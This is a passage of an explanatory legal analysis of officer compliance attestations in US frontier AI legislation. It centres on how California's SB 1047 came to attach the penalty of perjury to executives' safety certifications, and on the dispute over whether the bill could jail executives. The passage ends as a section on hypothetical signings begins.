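# Senior officer compliance attestations in US frontier AI legislation

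## What an officer's compliance attestation is

An officer attestation is a statement, signed by a named senior executive, that a company has complied with stated legal duties. American law uses such statements widely. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, chief executives and finance chiefs personally certify company reports (Zito 2020, *SOX 302 Certifications*). Prosecutors have required similar signed statements in plea agreements over foreign bribery, and federal health inspectors have required them in settlements with health-care companies. Statutes call the statement a certification, an attestation or a statement of compliance, but the label matters much less than the statement's wording.

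In 2024 California's legislature tried to extend officer attestations to the companies that build the most powerful AI models. Early drafts of its bill, SB 1047, required a yearly certification under penalty of perjury, which one version assigned to the chief technology officer or someone more senior. The final text kept the signature requirement without the penalty of perjury, and the governor vetoed the bill.

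An AI model gets its abilities from training, a very long computation that adjusts the numbers inside the model. A frontier model is one whose training took an exceptional amount of computing. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the law that California enacted a year after the veto, sets the threshold at more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), the same archive's copy of the vetoed bill, uses the same figure but also requires a training cost above $100 million. SB 53 defines a large frontier developer as a company that has trained or begun to train such a model and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

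SB 1047 required each developer to write a safety and security protocol, a plan for managing a model's risks throughout its life. The protocol had to set out the tests to run, the safeguards to apply and the conditions for shutting the model down. SB 53 calls a similar document a frontier AI framework. Both documents deal with very large risks, such as SB 1047's "critical harms", which included mass casualties from a biological weapon and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that do at least $500 million of damage.

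### The parts

One sentence of a federal rule on the national-security review of foreign investment contains nearly all the parts of an attestation. In FindLaw's version, the chief executive of the filing company, or someone the company has authorised, signs a written statement that the filing fully complies with the statute, the regulations and any agreement with the reviewing committee. The statement goes to the committee, and the federal false-statements law sets the penalties if it is untrue. An attestation may also include a knowledge qualifier, which is wording such as "to my knowledge" that limits what the signer vouches for.

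Each of these choices can make an attestation requirement weaker or stronger. If a rule lets the chief executive delegate the signature, the signer may have no power to fix anything. SB 1047 would have barred anyone below the chief technology officer from signing. The recipient matters because a statement that nobody can check provides little information. Under SB 1047, the statement would have gone to California's Attorney General, who could also have demanded the unredacted protocol and an outside auditor's unredacted report, and checked the statement against them. The public would have seen redacted copies of the protocol and the audit report, but the bill did not require publication of the statement itself. The consequences of a false statement can range from prosecution of the signer, through a fine on the company, to embarrassment alone.

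### One sentence, four ways

Suppose an invented developer, Acme, states on its letterhead that it followed its safety protocol, with no individual's name attached. This commits the corporation, and if the statement is false, a regulator can pursue the corporation. But no individual had to be sure it was true. The engineer who knows that a test stopped early, the manager who allowed it and the lawyer who drafted the letter may never have discussed the test with each other.

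An officer may instead make the statement personally: "I, Ruth Adler, chief technology officer, certify that Acme followed its safety protocol." The facts at issue are the same, but Adler vouches for them without qualification. If a team skipped a required test and hid this from her, her statement is false even though she is honest. Whether the law punishes honest error depends on the penalty clause. SB 1047's final statement of compliance also had no knowledge qualifier, though formally the developer submitted it and the officer signed it. The statement had to describe how the signing officer verified compliance: what materials the officer reviewed, what testing supported the statement, and how to contact any third parties on whom the developer had relied.

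Adler's lawyers would probably prefer "I, Ruth Adler, certify that to my knowledge Acme followed its safety protocol." The hidden skipped test no longer makes the statement false, because Adler is certifying only what she knows. The less she finds out, the lower her risk of signing a false statement. Drafters who see this problem add a duty to inquire. Paul Hastings' *Sign on the Dotted Line* quotes a health-care certification whose signer "has made reasonable inquiry" into a report and believes it accurate. A signer who never inquired has therefore made a false statement even if the report is accurate. Dechert's *Measure Twice, Cut Once* quotes a Justice Department version based on "the undersigned's review and understanding" of the compliance programme, which is weaker but still implies that a review took place.

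All three sentences concern steps, which makes them process attestations. Someone with access to Acme's records could in principle determine whether they are true. SB 1047 was meant to ensure this by requiring protocols to state their requirements objectively and in enough detail for a third party to tell whether the developer had met them.

The remaining version omits the steps: "I, Ruth Adler, certify that Acme's model poses no unreasonable risk of causing a critical harm." This is an outcome attestation, and nobody can verify it by checking a log. Adler is judging what the model might do when other people use it, and two careful experts with the same test results could disagree. Whether Acme followed the steps doesn't determine whether the statement is true, because the steps may be inadequate, or the risk may be reasonable without all of them.

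*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction for outside reviewers. In a compliance review, they check whether the company did what its framework requires, while in an adequacy review they judge whether the framework, as the company carries it out, is good enough for the risks.

Actual provisions tend to mix attestations about process with attestations about outcomes. SB 1047's signing officer had to attest to compliance with "the requirements of this section". That section contained checkable duties, such as implementing the protocol as written and keeping records of tests, but it also prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so the officer was partly attesting to safety. The drafters seem to have known that following the protocol might not be enough to prevent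 harm, since they also required the statement to assess that risk. The plea agreement of the commodities company Glencore required a certification that falls between process and outcome. According to Covington's *DOJ Signals Requirement for CEOs and CCOs to Provide Compliance Program Certifications* (2022), its signers had to certify a programme "reasonably designed to detect and prevent violations" of anti-corruption law, which goes beyond listing the steps taken but does not promise that nobody will pay a bribe.

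### Three devices that resemble it

SB 1047's final text contained an officer attestation and, alongside it, three other devices that are easy to mistake for one.

Developers had to designate senior personnel as responsible for ensuring that employees and contractors followed the protocol. A designated person may do that job badly, but designation alone produces no statement to anyone outside the company that could turn out to be false. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires even less on this point, since large frontier developers only have to give the state the names of three contacts to receive inquiries.

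SB 1047 also required a yearly independent audit, and the lead auditor had to sign the report to certify its results. Illinois has since enacted a similar signature requirement, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* adds that neither the auditor nor the developer may hold a financial interest in the other. This independence is an advantage. Homewood and colleagues point out that employees may tell an outside reviewer about problems they have kept from upper management, so an officer could attest to compliance without knowing about those problems. They also warn that a review can be inaccurate and create a false sense of security. Unlike an auditor, who does not run the company and can truthfully report that it failed, an officer who attests to compliance is vouching for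 an organisation that the officer helps to run, and has the power to correct a failure before signing.

The ban on false statements is the provision closest to an attestation. SB 53 prohibits a large frontier developer from making "a materially false or misleading statement" about its compliance with its own framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. SB 1047 had a narrower ban, and New York's act repeats SB 53's wording almost exactly. Liability falls on the company and does not depend on any officer's signature.

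A ban on false statements doesn't by itself require anyone to make a statement, as an attestation requirement does. But SB 53 separately requires large developers to publish a report with each new frontier model, including a summary of the steps they took to fulfil the framework. Together, the two rules require something close to the letterhead version of Acme's sentence, without Ruth Adler personally attesting to it.

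### What a signature is supposed to add

Supporters of officer attestations claim several benefits from requiring a named officer to sign. The most practical is that an executive who has to sign will ask questions first, and will often demand sub-certifications, internal statements in which subordinates vouch for their own part of the work. If this is right, companies should find and fix more problems in the weeks before a signature is due than they otherwise would. But if subordinates sign the sub-certifications as a matter of routine, the process only adds paperwork.

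Another claim is that certifications assign responsibility. *Certification as Sabotage*, a 2018 comment in the Yale Law Journal, gives the fullest theory of this, treating certifications as tools to "localize accountability". Large organisations spread a decision over so many people that no one can be blamed for it, and a certification singles out one of them. "My name is going on that document," said Chuck Hagel, who as Secretary of Defense had to certify transfers of prisoners out of Guantánamo Bay.

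A signed attestation also gives investigators evidence after a disaster, because it is a dated document showing who vouched for what. Where the law requires a description of how compliance was checked, as SB 1047 did, it also shows the basis for the attestation. The document's value depends on whether regulators and courts use it, which can be judged from the enforcement record in other fields.

An attestation may also deter lying, if people are less willing to lie under their own name than under a company's. This effect is hard to separate from that of the penalty behind the signature, so the most useful cases for studying it would be those where the signature requirement stayed and the penalty changed.

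Justice Department officials have also argued that requiring a compliance chief's signature gives that person more power inside the firm, because someone whose signature the company needs is harder to ignore, according to *With Great 'Empowerment' Comes Great Responsibility (and Risk) for CCOs* (Cass, Clark and Nzegwu, 2023). Cass and colleagues, who advise compliance chiefs, are more inclined to see the requirement as a threat to their clients.

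The oldest objection is that signing becomes a formality. In the early 1980s Congress allowed military aid to El Salvador only if President Reagan certified that its government was making progress on human rights. He did so despite evidence of abuses. Members of Congress put that evidence, which *Certification as Sabotage* calls "voluminous", before a court, but the court declined to examine whether he was right. Federal agencies can similarly certify that a new rule will have no significant economic impact on a substantial number of small businesses. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *Unlawful Disregard for Small Business Regulatory Burdens* (2026) concludes that agencies "routinely" did so without the factual basis the law requires. The office was building a case against the previous administration, so the word "routinely" deserves some caution. Still, the pattern is what one would expect when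 signing is easy and refusing to sign means extra work.

Critics also fear scapegoating, where the signer has little power over what is being certified. Radical Compliance's *On Compliance Officers Certifying Their Programs* supports this point with guidance from FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator. FINRA holds executives with supervisory roles liable for compliance failures and generally treats the compliance chief as their adviser. Requiring the compliance chief to certify confuses the two roles. The criticism mostly doesn't apply to SB 1047's choice of signer, since a chief technology officer typically has real authority over how a model gets built. It would apply if signers in practice passed the blame down through sub-certifications, so it matters who actually bears the consequences when an attestation proves false.

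The last objection is that attestation makes officers over-cautious, and Guantánamo is the extreme case. From the start of 2011, the Secretary of Defense had to certify before each transfer abroad that the receiving country had taken the steps "necessary to ensure" that the prisoner could not return to terrorism. Eighty-nine men were then on the list recommended for transfer, and for nearly three years the Pentagon approved none of them. Robert Gates and Leon Panetta, the secretaries for most of that time, made no certifications, and Panetta said the provision required him to "sign my life away". A panel of officials from six agencies had to agree that a prisoner's detention was no longer necessary before a proposal reached the secretary, so the process stalled at the secretary's individual signature. Congress later loosened the standard to require that the risk be "substantially mitigated",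 and in 2014 the White House sent the Pentagon a memo that defined the phrase by a checklist of possible steps, which moved the attestation from outcome back towards process.

A critic who predicts both ritual signing and over-caution under the same law should explain when to expect each, since they are opposites. *Certification as Sabotage* offers one explanation, which is that signers balk when they stand to get much blame for a bad result and little credit for a good one. An AI executive would face enormous blame after a catastrophe, but a successful launch brings money and prestige that a defense secretary does not get from a prisoner transfer, so the pull towards signing should be stronger for the executive.

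The timing supports the same conclusion. The Guantánamo certification had to come before the transfer, whereas SB 1047's final text required the first statement within 30 days after a model's release. An officer's refusal to sign would have put the company in breach, but would not itself have kept the model off the market.

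## SB 1047's early drafts and certification under penalty of perjury

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced SB 1047 on February 7, 2024. The encyclopaedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* traces it to SB 294, a September 2023 bill in which Wiener declared his intentions for AI law. Three advocacy groups sponsored SB 1047: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. A coalition of business associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it, and so did the trade group Chamber of Progress.

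SB 1047 was meant to make developers of the most powerful models take precautions before a catastrophe. Wiener explained his threshold of 10^26 operations in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis of the March 20 version. He argued that the largest existing models had probably used about 10^25 and that testers had found warning signs in them but no hazardous capabilities, so it was prudent to test anything much larger. The committee thought only a handful of companies could reach the threshold. Until June, the bill also covered any model likely to perform as well as a 10^26 model from 2024.

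Under the early drafts, if one of those companies concluded that a model was too weak to be dangerous, it had to certify the basis for that conclusion. If it could not reach that conclusion, it had to certify every year that it was complying with the bill's safety duties. Only the annual certification needed a senior officer's signature, and it was not made under penalty of perjury until mid-April.

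### Certifying that a model is harmless

A positive safety determination was a developer's finding that it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that a model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. Digital Policy Alert's *Introduced Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* gives the same definition for the bill as introduced. A hazardous capability was one that would make the bill's critical harms significantly easier to cause, even if it emerged only after outside experts modified the model to demonstrate it.

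The developer had to consider whether a model qualified for a positive safety determination before training, when there was no model to test. A planned model qualified if it would score lower on every relevant benchmark, and have no greater general capability, than either a smaller model that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities" or another model that already had a positive safety determination. This reduced paperwork, but a mistake about one model could carry over to every weaker model the developer compared with it.

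The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), as amended on April 8, required a developer that made the determination to submit "a certification under penalty of perjury that specifies the basis for that conclusion". In return, the developer was exempt from nearly all the bill's other duties, although it still had to report safety incidents. The bill did not say which person at the company should sign the certification.

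If the developer could not clear the model before training, it could try again afterwards using test results. If it succeeded, it had to file a further certification describing the testing method, the results and the basis for the determination. The filing was due within 90 days, and no later than 30 days after the model's release.

The determination was fully an outcome attestation, because it concerned what anyone could make a model do. When made before training, it was also a forecast. The certification was narrower, because it had to specify the basis for the determination. If Acme, the hypothetical developer from the previous section, certified that its planned model would score below an older one on every benchmark, a prosecutor could ask whether Acme's own projections showed the opposite. It would be far harder to show that someone knew an untrained model would be dangerous.

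### Certifying compliance every year

Under the April 8 text, the developer had to certify every year that it was complying with "the requirements of this section", and its chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign. The certification applied to models without a positive safety determination, and the committee expected most models to lack one at the pre-training stage.

As in the final text, "this section" included duties about both process and outcome. An officer could check company records to see whether the company had protected the model against theft, built the ability to shut it down and reviewed its protocol every year. The officer could not check in this way whether the company had met its duty not to train or release a model that still posed an unreasonable risk.

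The certification also had to describe the hazardous capabilities that the model had or might reasonably have, give the results of testing, and assess the risk that following the protocol would not be enough to prevent harm. The officer was therefore not promising that the model was harmless. A company in full compliance might still have to report that its model could help someone build a biological weapon and that the safeguards it had put in place might fail. A certification with these details is much more useful to a regulator than a bare declaration of compliance.

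Neither certification had a knowledge qualifier.

### When perjury reached the annual certification

In its account of the March 20 version, the Senate Judiciary Committee wrote that the developer would certify its pre-training determination under penalty of perjury, but did not mention perjury for the post-training or annual certifications. The April 8 text likewise uses the phrase "under penalty of perjury" only once in its operative provisions, in the paragraph on determinations made before training.

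The April 8 text expanded the crime of perjury through the pre-training certification, which the legislature's lawyers left out of their digest at the top of the bill. The digest did mention an annual certification "of compliance" with an officer's signature, and its next sentence began, "By expanding the scope of the crime of perjury". Someone who read only the digest would naturally conclude that the officer was signing under penalty of perjury. The sentence about perjury was there because of a rule on reimbursement. California has to reimburse local governments for certain costs that state law imposes on them, but the bill's closing section relied on an exception for costs that arise from creating or changing a crime.

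Amendments on April 16, 2024 added the penalty of perjury to the annual certification. The amended text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), required an "annual certification under penalty of perjury of compliance with the requirements of this section". The same amendments added perjury to the post-training certification and corrected the digest to match. The bill had previously attached a criminal penalty to a certification that named no signer, but not to the one that did. After the amendments, a chief technology officer who wilfully certified compliance, knowing that the company had not complied, would have committed a crime.

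| Text | Harmlessness, before training | Harmlessness, after training | Annual compliance, signed by an officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 20 and April 8 | Perjury | No perjury | No perjury |
| April 16 and June 5 | Perjury | Perjury | Perjury |
| Assembly committee's proposal, June 18 | Abolished | Abolished; new compliance certification within 30 days of release, with perjury | Perjury, plus an account of how the officer checked |

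The change probably started with the Senate Judiciary Committee. In its analysis for the April 2 hearing, the committee suggested that Wiener might "harmonize the certification process at all points in the development process" with the pre-training rule. That passage was directly about the post-training certification, which differed from the pre-training one most obviously on perjury. Whoever drafted the amendments two weeks later seems to have read "all points" to include the annual certification too. If so, the perjury language, the most contentious wording in the provision, was added for consistency, though someone may have wanted it there for other reasons.

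Other changes on April 16 affected what the officer would be swearing to. The April 8 text had required developers to implement all "covered guidance", which included any best practice that relevant experts in academia or the nonprofit sector generally recognised. Opponents had complained that nobody could tell what would qualify. The new text limited the term to guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the state, plus the practices of comparable developers, which made the officer's statement easier to verify. But the amendments also added a duty to take "other measures that are reasonably necessary" to prevent or manage hazardous capabilities, and this duty was so open-ended that an officer could hardly be sure of having met it.

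The April 16 text also made it harder for a signing officer to remain ignorant. Developers had to give employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting non-compliance or false statements about the protocol, and share those reports with "nonconflicted officers and directors" at least once a quarter. A chief technology officer who received a report of a skipped test in March could not easily claim in December to have believed that the tests were complete. This safeguard only worked if the report reached the signer, and an officer whose own conduct was at issue might well count as conflicted. Still, it did more than any other provision in the early drafts to address the concern that signers could protect themselves by not asking questions.

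### Honest mistakes

A developer that made a good-faith error in a positive safety determination before training still counted as compliant if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it had met the duties it had originally avoided. This rule made sense because the determination was a forecast, and training would often be the first chance to discover that it was wrong.

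A separate provision withdrew protection from developers whose determinations were unreasonable. A determination was unreasonable if it was inaccurate because the developer had ignored a reasonably foreseeable risk or a weakness in its testing. A problem counted as foreseeable if another developer of a comparable model had identified it by the time of release. The text did not require that other developer to have published its finding, so a company could in principle have acted unreasonably by missing something that only a competitor knew.

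The Senate Judiciary Committee pointed out that the two provisions were hard to reconcile, because an error can be both honest and unreasonable. The April 16 amendments resolved this in the developer's favour by providing that an error the developer made in good faith and reported on time would not count as unreasonable.

The protection applied only to determinations made before training, and the 30 days could run out before the public had used the model. A developer that discovered the hazardous capability after release could not rely on the protection. The annual certification had no equivalent, so a company that found a mistake in its certification had no set procedure for correcting it. An officer who had signed the certification honestly would not have committed perjury, which requires a knowing falsehood, but the Attorney General could still sue the company over the underlying failure.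 In the April texts, the civil penalty could reach 10 percent of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30 percent for a later one.

### The Frontier Model Division

Every certification would have gone to the Frontier Model Division, a new office in California's Department of Technology. The Division would have set the annual certification's format and due date, and could have required further information in it. It would have charged a fee for each submission, reviewed the certifications and published summarised findings, but not the certifications themselves.

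The Division would have reviewed certifications but not approved them, and developers would not have had to wait for an answer before training or releasing a model. If the Division suspected a violation, it could have advised the Attorney General, who could have brought a civil case.

The Division could have compared the officer's statement with the developer's safety protocol, which developers also had to submit and which had to describe the tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. But it could not inspect the company to check whether the tests had taken place. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that supported the bill, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that large technology companies "should not be grading their own homework". It asked the legislature either to let the Division audit developers or to require independent audits. The committee was sympathetic and suggested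 that Wiener strengthen the roles of the Division and the Attorney General. Without an audit, a false certification would most likely have come to light through a whistleblower or a disaster.

The Division also had some control over what the certification covered. Developers had to implement its relevant guidance, and their protocols had to meet any criteria it set. An officer who certified compliance with "this section" two years in a row might therefore have been vouching for considerably more the second time, even if the statute had not changed. The Division's other tasks included drafting model jury instructions for cases under the bill. Those instructions had to take into account how far a developer had complied with its own protocol, so the officer's certification could easily have been used as evidence in such a case.

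### The Assembly's rewrite

The Senate amended the bill again on April 30 and May 16, and passed it 32–1 on May 21. When the Assembly took it up, all three certifications were still made under penalty of perjury. But the California Legislature's June 5 text lowered the standard for certifying that a model was harmless. Instead of having to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability, the developer had to provide "reasonable assurance" that there was none, which under a new definition did not mean full or practical certainty.

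The June 5 text also dropped the performance test for covered models and added the $100 million threshold for training cost. It now based civil penalties on the cost of computing power, so the maximum for a first violation was about $10 million for a model just over the threshold. Courts could not impose these penalties for violations before 2026, but the text did not delay liability for perjury. In principle, an officer could have faced prosecution for a false certification while the company could not be fined for the violation that the certification concealed.

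The April 16 amendments renamed the positive safety determination a "limited duty exemption" and made it optional, so that a developer "may" rather than "shall" consider before training whether a model qualified. The new name was more accurate, because the old one suggested an official finding of safety rather than the developer's own claim to be excused from duties.

The exemption was removed within the month. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on June 18, proposed abolishing it for two reasons. The first came from the California Chamber of Commerce, which had called the pre-training assessment a "perpetual catch-22" because a developer had to test a model to know whether it was dangerous, but could not train the model until it knew. The second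 was the committee's own: exempting some models above the threshold made little sense when the bill treated such models as inherently risky.

The Chamber's argument misread the bill. The Senate Judiciary Committee had already explained in April that a developer that could not make the determination could still train the model if it put the safeguards in place first. From April 16, a developer did not have to consider the question at all. The Chamber was right that it is strange to certify the properties of something that does not exist yet, especially under penalty of perjury. But the committee had a better reason for abolition. A company that could clear its own model based on a benchmark forecast had an obvious incentive to do so, and would then also have escaped the annual certification.

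With the exemption gone, every developer of a covered model would have to file the annual certification for as long as the model remained in commercial or public use. The committee kept the penalty of perjury and the officer's signature, and added a requirement to describe how the "signing officer" had verified compliance, which stayed in the final text. From 2028, the certification would also have to include a certificate of compliance from an accredited outside auditor. Developers would also have to file a new certification of compliance, again under penalty of perjury, within 30 days of a model's first release, but the proposed text named no signing officer for it.

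The committee also tightened what the officer would attest to. Earlier drafts required developers to "refrain" from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, and the committee worried that this only obliged them to try. The committee's version provided that a developer "shall not" release such a model. The stand-alone attestation about outcomes was gone, but the annual certification, signed by a particular officer, now included a firmer judgement about them.

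The committee's version also moved the Frontier Model Division to the Government Operations Agency and put it under a five-member board. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists new versions of the bill on June 20 and July 3. A July 19 client summary by the law firm Orrick (2024) places the Division in that agency, so at least that part of the rewrite had gone through by then. The perjury provision stayed in the bill until the August amendments.

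### What the committees said about perjury

Neither committee argued for or against the perjury clause. The Senate Judiciary Committee reported that the pre-training certification carried the penalty and proposed harmonising the other certifications with it, but did not say why a criminal penalty was appropriate. The closest thing to an argument in its analysis is a statement of support from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who wanted "legislation with real teeth", though he was talking about the bill as a whole.

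In the analysis, Chamber of Progress called the certification requirements "unaccountably broad and hopelessly unworkable" because developers would have to guard against every conceivable harm, including harms that other people caused with their models. That is an objection to the duties, and it would apply equally to an unsigned report. None of the objections in the analysis was about perjury, but this one matters more when perjury is involved, because an officer who is unsure what a duty requires cannot be sure that a statement of compliance is true. The Senate committee partly agreed, calling the language on guidance "arguably overly vague". It wanted concrete standards that would give developers clear direction and let prosecutors hold them to it.

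The Assembly committee said the bill's requirements were "not onerous", referring to the risk assessments and the small number of companies affected. Its summary of the bill listed the annual certification but did not mention perjury, although the full text at the end of the same document did. A legislator who relied on the summary would not have known that the bill exposed a company's chief technology officer to prosecution.

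Neither committee named an existing law as a model when discussing the certifications. The Senate committee compared the bill's duties with President Biden's executive order on AI and the voluntary commitments seven AI companies made at the White House in 2023. As the committee described them, those covered testing, security and information sharing, and none required an executive to certify anything personally. Sarbanes-Oxley would have been the obvious comparison, because it backs an officer's signature with a criminal penalty, and it would have given the committees two decades of experience to examine.

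## The dispute over whether executives could be jailed

The committees did not debate the perjury clause, but opponents of SB 1047 were telling startup founders that the bill could put them in prison. Wiener called this claim "baseless" in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* on May 20, 2024, the day before the Senate vote (Wiener, 2024). On June 18, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection tried to "set the record straight" about other misconceptions, such as that the bill created a licensing scheme, but it did not mention prison. Over the next three days, two of Silicon Valley's best-known investors repeated the claim about prison.

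### What the critics claimed

On June 19 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) published *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, an interview with Anjney Midha (2024), one of its partners. The firm's introduction warned that misrepresenting a model's capabilities to the Frontier Model Division "could land a developer in jail for perjury". The interviewer added that the bill would impose "civil and in some cases criminal liability on model developers". Midha went further, describing the bill as making developers criminally liable "when downstream users do something bad". He predicted that no rational founder or academic would "risk jail time or financial ruin" to advance the field.

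Two days later the startup accelerator Y Combinator released a letter to the chairs of the Assembly's judiciary and privacy committees. More than 140 founders of AI startups had signed it, according to *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (Gardiner and Korte, 2024). *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill* (Silicon Republic, 2024) quotes the founders' claim that caused most of the argument, that because of the penalty of perjury, people who build AI "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". They called this a standard of product liability that "no other product in the world suffers from".

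Other critics made similar claims. While the bill was waiting for its Assembly vote, From the New World's online polemic *Block SB 1047* predicted that it would "incarcerate developers who fail to predict how their AI models will be used". Chamber of Progress's *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* attacked a version that still had the pre-training certification. It argued that developers could not foresee every harm, and that failing to do so "could result in being charged with perjury".

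Daniel Jeffries, chief executive of the startup Kentaurus AI, made a more careful complaint in an interview for *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024), published on July 15. He said that he had read every version of the bill and that its essence had not changed. Developers still had to sign a certification under penalty of perjury, he said, and the standards were "written in a frustratingly vague way".

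### Wiener's reply and a16z's answer

Wiener had written in the May letter that the bill's only criminal penalties were for perjury, which he defined as "intentionally lying to the government". He thought them appropriate because the risks to public safety were so serious. "No one gets convicted of perjury for honest mistakes," he wrote. When Y Combinator's letter appeared, he told Gardiner and Korte, "This is not a bill that's going to send anyone to prison."

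His fullest reply was a July 1 open letter to both firms, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (Wiener, 2024). He called Y Combinator's sentence "categorically false" and a scare tactic. "Good faith mistakes are not perjury," he wrote. He said the same of harms that result from a model and wrong predictions about its performance. He compared the certification to a driver's licence application or a tax return, where lying is also a crime. He also said startups would not have to certify anything, since the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train.

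The firm replied in a letter of August 2 (a16z 2024), which contains a much better argument than the June interview. a16z conceded that Wiener was "generally correct that perjury requires purposeful conduct". But it pointed out that officers would have to swear to judgements as well as past facts. They would have to describe the nature and magnitude of the critical harms that a model might reasonably cause, and assess the risk that the safety protocol would not prevent them. a16z feared that an officer could face criminal liability for leaving out "some dire consequence, regardless of likelihood".

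a16z also wrote that, to its knowledge, software developers had never before had to certify their products' risks under penalty of perjury "even before those products are made commercially available". The last part was probably out of date, because the Assembly committee's rewrite in June had tied the certifications to models already in commercial or public use.

Brookings' commentary *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (September 27, 2024) mostly sided with Wiener. It listed the meaning of perjury among four points that opponents had misrepresented, and quoted one critic's claim that the Frontier Model Division could jail developers for "the thoughtcrime of doing AI research". It also made a small mistake, saying that developers would have sworn to the safety protocols when they would have sworn to the certifications. Its legal argument relied on the rule that perjury requires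 stating something as true while knowing it is false. That is the core of the offence, but California's definition has other parts, and one of them makes Wiener's position harder to defend.

### Perjury in California

Section 118 of the Penal Code, in FindLaw's *California Code, Penal Code*, applies to written certifications under penalty of perjury as well as to testimony in court. The standard jury instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 2640. Perjury (Pen. Code, § 118)* (2025), breaks the offence into elements. For a signing officer, a prosecutor would have to prove that:

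1. she certified something under penalty of perjury, in circumstances where the law permits this;
2. she wilfully stated that the information was true even though she knew it was false;
3. the information was material;
4. she knew she was making the statement under penalty of perjury;
5. she intended to certify falsely;
6. she signed the certificate and delivered it to someone else, intending it to circulate as true.

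Under the instruction, a defendant who actually believed the statement is also not guilty, "even if the defendant's belief was mistaken". This is the legal basis for Wiener's reply. The fifth element also answers part of a16z's letter, in which the firm argued that perjury requires only "willfulness", meaning willingness to do the act and knowledge of the facts. a16z took that definition from general jury instructions, but for perjury the Judicial Council of California cites case law that requires a specific intent to testify falsely.

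Materiality is less settled. In a court case, information is material if it would probably influence the outcome, but the Council warns judges that this definition does not suit disclosure forms and leaves them to supply another. The judge in the first AI case would therefore have had to decide what made a false statement about a model material. Under section 123 of the code, as reproduced by Justia, it would have been no defence that the officer did not realise the statement was material, or that it had no effect.

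Section 118(b)'s corroboration rule protects defendants by barring a conviction when the only proof of falsity is the contradicting testimony of one person other than the defendant. A lone whistleblower's testimony would therefore need support, which test logs or emails could provide because the section allows indirect evidence. The court in *People v. Dixon* described an older, stricter rule under which at least one witness had to give direct evidence of falsity.

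Perjury is a felony. Shouse Law, a criminal defence firm, gives the maximum sentence as four years in custody, with probation as an alternative. In a 2004 California Court of Appeal case, for example, a man named Rubio had received the middle term of three years for testifying that he had no tattoos.

### Section 125 and the officer who does not know

Neither Wiener nor Brookings mentioned section 125. In FindLaw's text, that section treats "an unqualified statement of that which one does not know to be true" the same as a statement that one knows to be false. The jury instruction includes this rule as an optional paragraph, which the judge reads on request if the evidence supports it.

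SB 1047 had no knowledge qualifier, so its certification was an unqualified statement. A chief technology officer cannot personally know that hundreds of employees followed every step of a protocol. Read literally, section 125 would therefore make almost any false certification perjury, even if the officer had made it honestly.

The California Supreme Court rejected the literal reading in 1898. Carl Von Tiedeman had been tried for attempting to record a forged deed to a block of land in San Francisco, and his defence was that a woman posing as the owner had deceived him. When a lawyer showed him a photograph and asked whether this was the woman, he answered, "Certainly," and prosecutors then charged him with perjury. At the perjury trial, the judge told the jury that if the picture showed someone else, Von Tiedeman could not have known it was her, so he had committed perjury by answering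 positively. The jury convicted him.

In *People v. Von Tiedeman*, Justice Garoutte reversed the conviction because under such an instruction "a person with the most honest intentions could be convicted". He held that courts must read section 125 together with section 118, which requires wilfulness. The prosecution must show that the speaker was aware of not knowing whether the statement was true and meant others to take it as true anyway. In Garoutte's view, such a person would be guilty even if the statement happened to be correct. But he also quoted with approval a treatise's view that an honest witness does not commit perjury even where "a little diligence" would have revealed the mistake. An officer who honestly believes her statement therefore does not commit perjury, even if she was careless in forming that belief.

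A later case is slightly less favourable to defendants. Fourt (1959), in *People v. Bass*, upheld the conviction of a man who had testified that a particular doctor gave him narcotics and a prescription, when the doctor had never treated him. Bass claimed that he had been drunk at the time and was relying on what the prescription form said. The appeal court thought that he had "at the very least" spoken recklessly about something he did not know to be true, and that this "might well constitute perjury". It contrasted him with someone who "justifiably believed" a statement. The word "justifiably" is probably not enough to establish that an unreasonable belief is no defence, since the court was also convinced that Bass had set out to deceive, and the Supreme Court's decision is the higher authority.

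Wiener's statement about good-faith mistakes still holds. His claim in the July letter that criminal liability "is limited to people who intentionally lie to the government" is harder to defend. An officer who certifies compliance without knowing whether the company complied may not be lying about the company, but she is misrepresenting what she knows, and section 125 treats that as the same offence. Wiener's comparison with a driver's licence application overlooks that applicants know the facts they attest to, such as their own names, whereas an officer vouches for other people's work.

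### Four signings

Suppose SB 1047 had become law in the form the Assembly committee proposed in June, and Ruth Adler, the fictional chief technology officer of Acme, had to sign the required annual certification. The document would state that Acme had complied and describe how she verified this.

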